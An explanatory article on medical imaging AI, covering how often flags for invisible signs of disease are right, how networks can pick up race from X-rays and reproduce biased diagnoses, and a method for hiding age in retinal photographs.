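Software that marks suspicious regions has helped doctors find more cancers in mammograms and more growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hypothesizes that it helps because doctors can easily check each flag by looking at the marked spot. If the hypothesis is right, flags for signs that doctors can't see will be much harder to use, because the tissue will look normal whether the flag is right or wrong.

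She then has to rely on how often such flags are right. If a share p of people have the disease, and the program flags a share s of them and a share f of healthy people, the chance that a flagged person has it is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

If one person in 1,000 has the disease and the program flags 73% of people who have it, as the pancreatic cancer program did, then among 100,000 people it finds 73 of the 100 cases. The table shows how much the false alarm rate matters. The first row uses the pancreatic cancer program's rate, and the other rates are assumptions.

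| Healthy people flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 18,881 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 42% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one flag in 69, or 1.4%, is right. Finding every case would raise that share only to 2.0%. Using the program on people at higher risk would help much more. If one in 100 of them had the disease, about 13% of the flags would be right.

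Each flag also leads to follow-up. If that cost $1,000 per person, following up the 5,068 people flagged at the 5% rate would cost about $5.1 million, or $69,000 for each case found. If follow-up included an invasive test that seriously harmed one person in 200, it would harm about 25 people, nearly all of them healthy. These prices and risks are invented for the example, but real costs and harms would also grow with the number of people flagged.

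Follow-up is particularly difficult when doctors can see nothing abnormal on the scan. A surgeon has no lump to take a sample from. A second normal-looking scan doesn't clear the patient, because the first one looked normal too. Running the program again may not help, since any feature of a healthy person's body that caused a false alarm will probably still be there. Doctors might have to keep monitoring the patient until a tumour would have become visible, which could take more than a year.

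### Race in a diagnosis

A network trained to detect disease could use a patient's race without anyone noticing, since networks can identify race from chest X-rays in which radiologists see almost no sign of it. Deleting race from the patient's chart would not prevent this. This ability doesn't show that a particular diagnostic network uses race, but if the training labels were racially biased, using race would help the network match them.

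Wiens, one of the senior researchers on the heat-map experiment, says that if doctors underdiagnose heart failure in women, a network may learn to associate being female with a lower risk. The same could happen with race. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two racial groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. Then 18% of the first group and 12% of the second will be labelled as having the disease. A network that can tell the groups apart will match the labels better if it lowers its scores for the second group.

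Suppose doctors missed 10% of the cases of a disease in one racial group and 40% in another, and a network trained on their diagnoses used information about race in the X-rays to reproduce those errors. It would score well when tested against the same diagnoses. A radiologist would have little chance of noticing the problem case by case, and a heat map would probably not help, because the information about race seems to be spread across most of the X-ray. Researchers would have to compare the network's errors in the two groups, using a label that doesn't depend on doctors' diagnoses. They would need to know each test patient's race and have a laboratory test result for everyone, including people whom doctors had considered healthy.

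### Photographs that are not anonymous

Removing the name and date of birth from a retinal photograph leaves the patient's sex and approximate age in the picture. Networks can also match two photographs of the same eye, so someone with a named photograph could search an anonymous collection for the same person. *RetinaGuard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical insurer that collects retinal photographs for one purpose and secretly uses them to assess its customers' health.

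Their software tries to hide retinal age while keeping the photograph useful to doctors. One network turns the photograph into a set of features, a second weakens or strengthens those features, and a third rebuilds the picture. Training reduces the total

0.4 × (similarity of the age features before and after) + 0.4 × (change in the pixels) + 0.2 × (change in the disease features).

Altering the photographs raised the average error of four age-predicting networks from 2.3 years to about 5 on one collection, and from 1.4 years to about 6 on another. Accuracy at detecting diabetic damage and glaucoma hardly changed. Three ophthalmologists who tried to tell the altered photographs from real ones were right 54% of the time, so they could not see that anything was missing.

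The protection is only partial. In six of the eight tests, the predictions still accounted for some of the variation in age, and in one test they accounted for 76% of it. The rise in error also looks larger than it would in ordinary use, because Luo and colleagues tested only photographs from which the networks had originally predicted age to within three years, and almost any alteration would make such accurate predictions worse.

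In the other two tests the predictions were worse than guessing the average age. This doesn't prove that the information about age was gone, though Luo and colleagues think it does, because the age-predicting networks had learned from unaltered photographs. An insurer with the software could alter photographs of people whose ages it knew and train a new network on them. If that network could predict age from altered photographs, the information would still have been there. Sex and identity would need separate protection, and few researchers are working on it. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, found that most studies were about explanations and comparatively few were about privacy or fairness.
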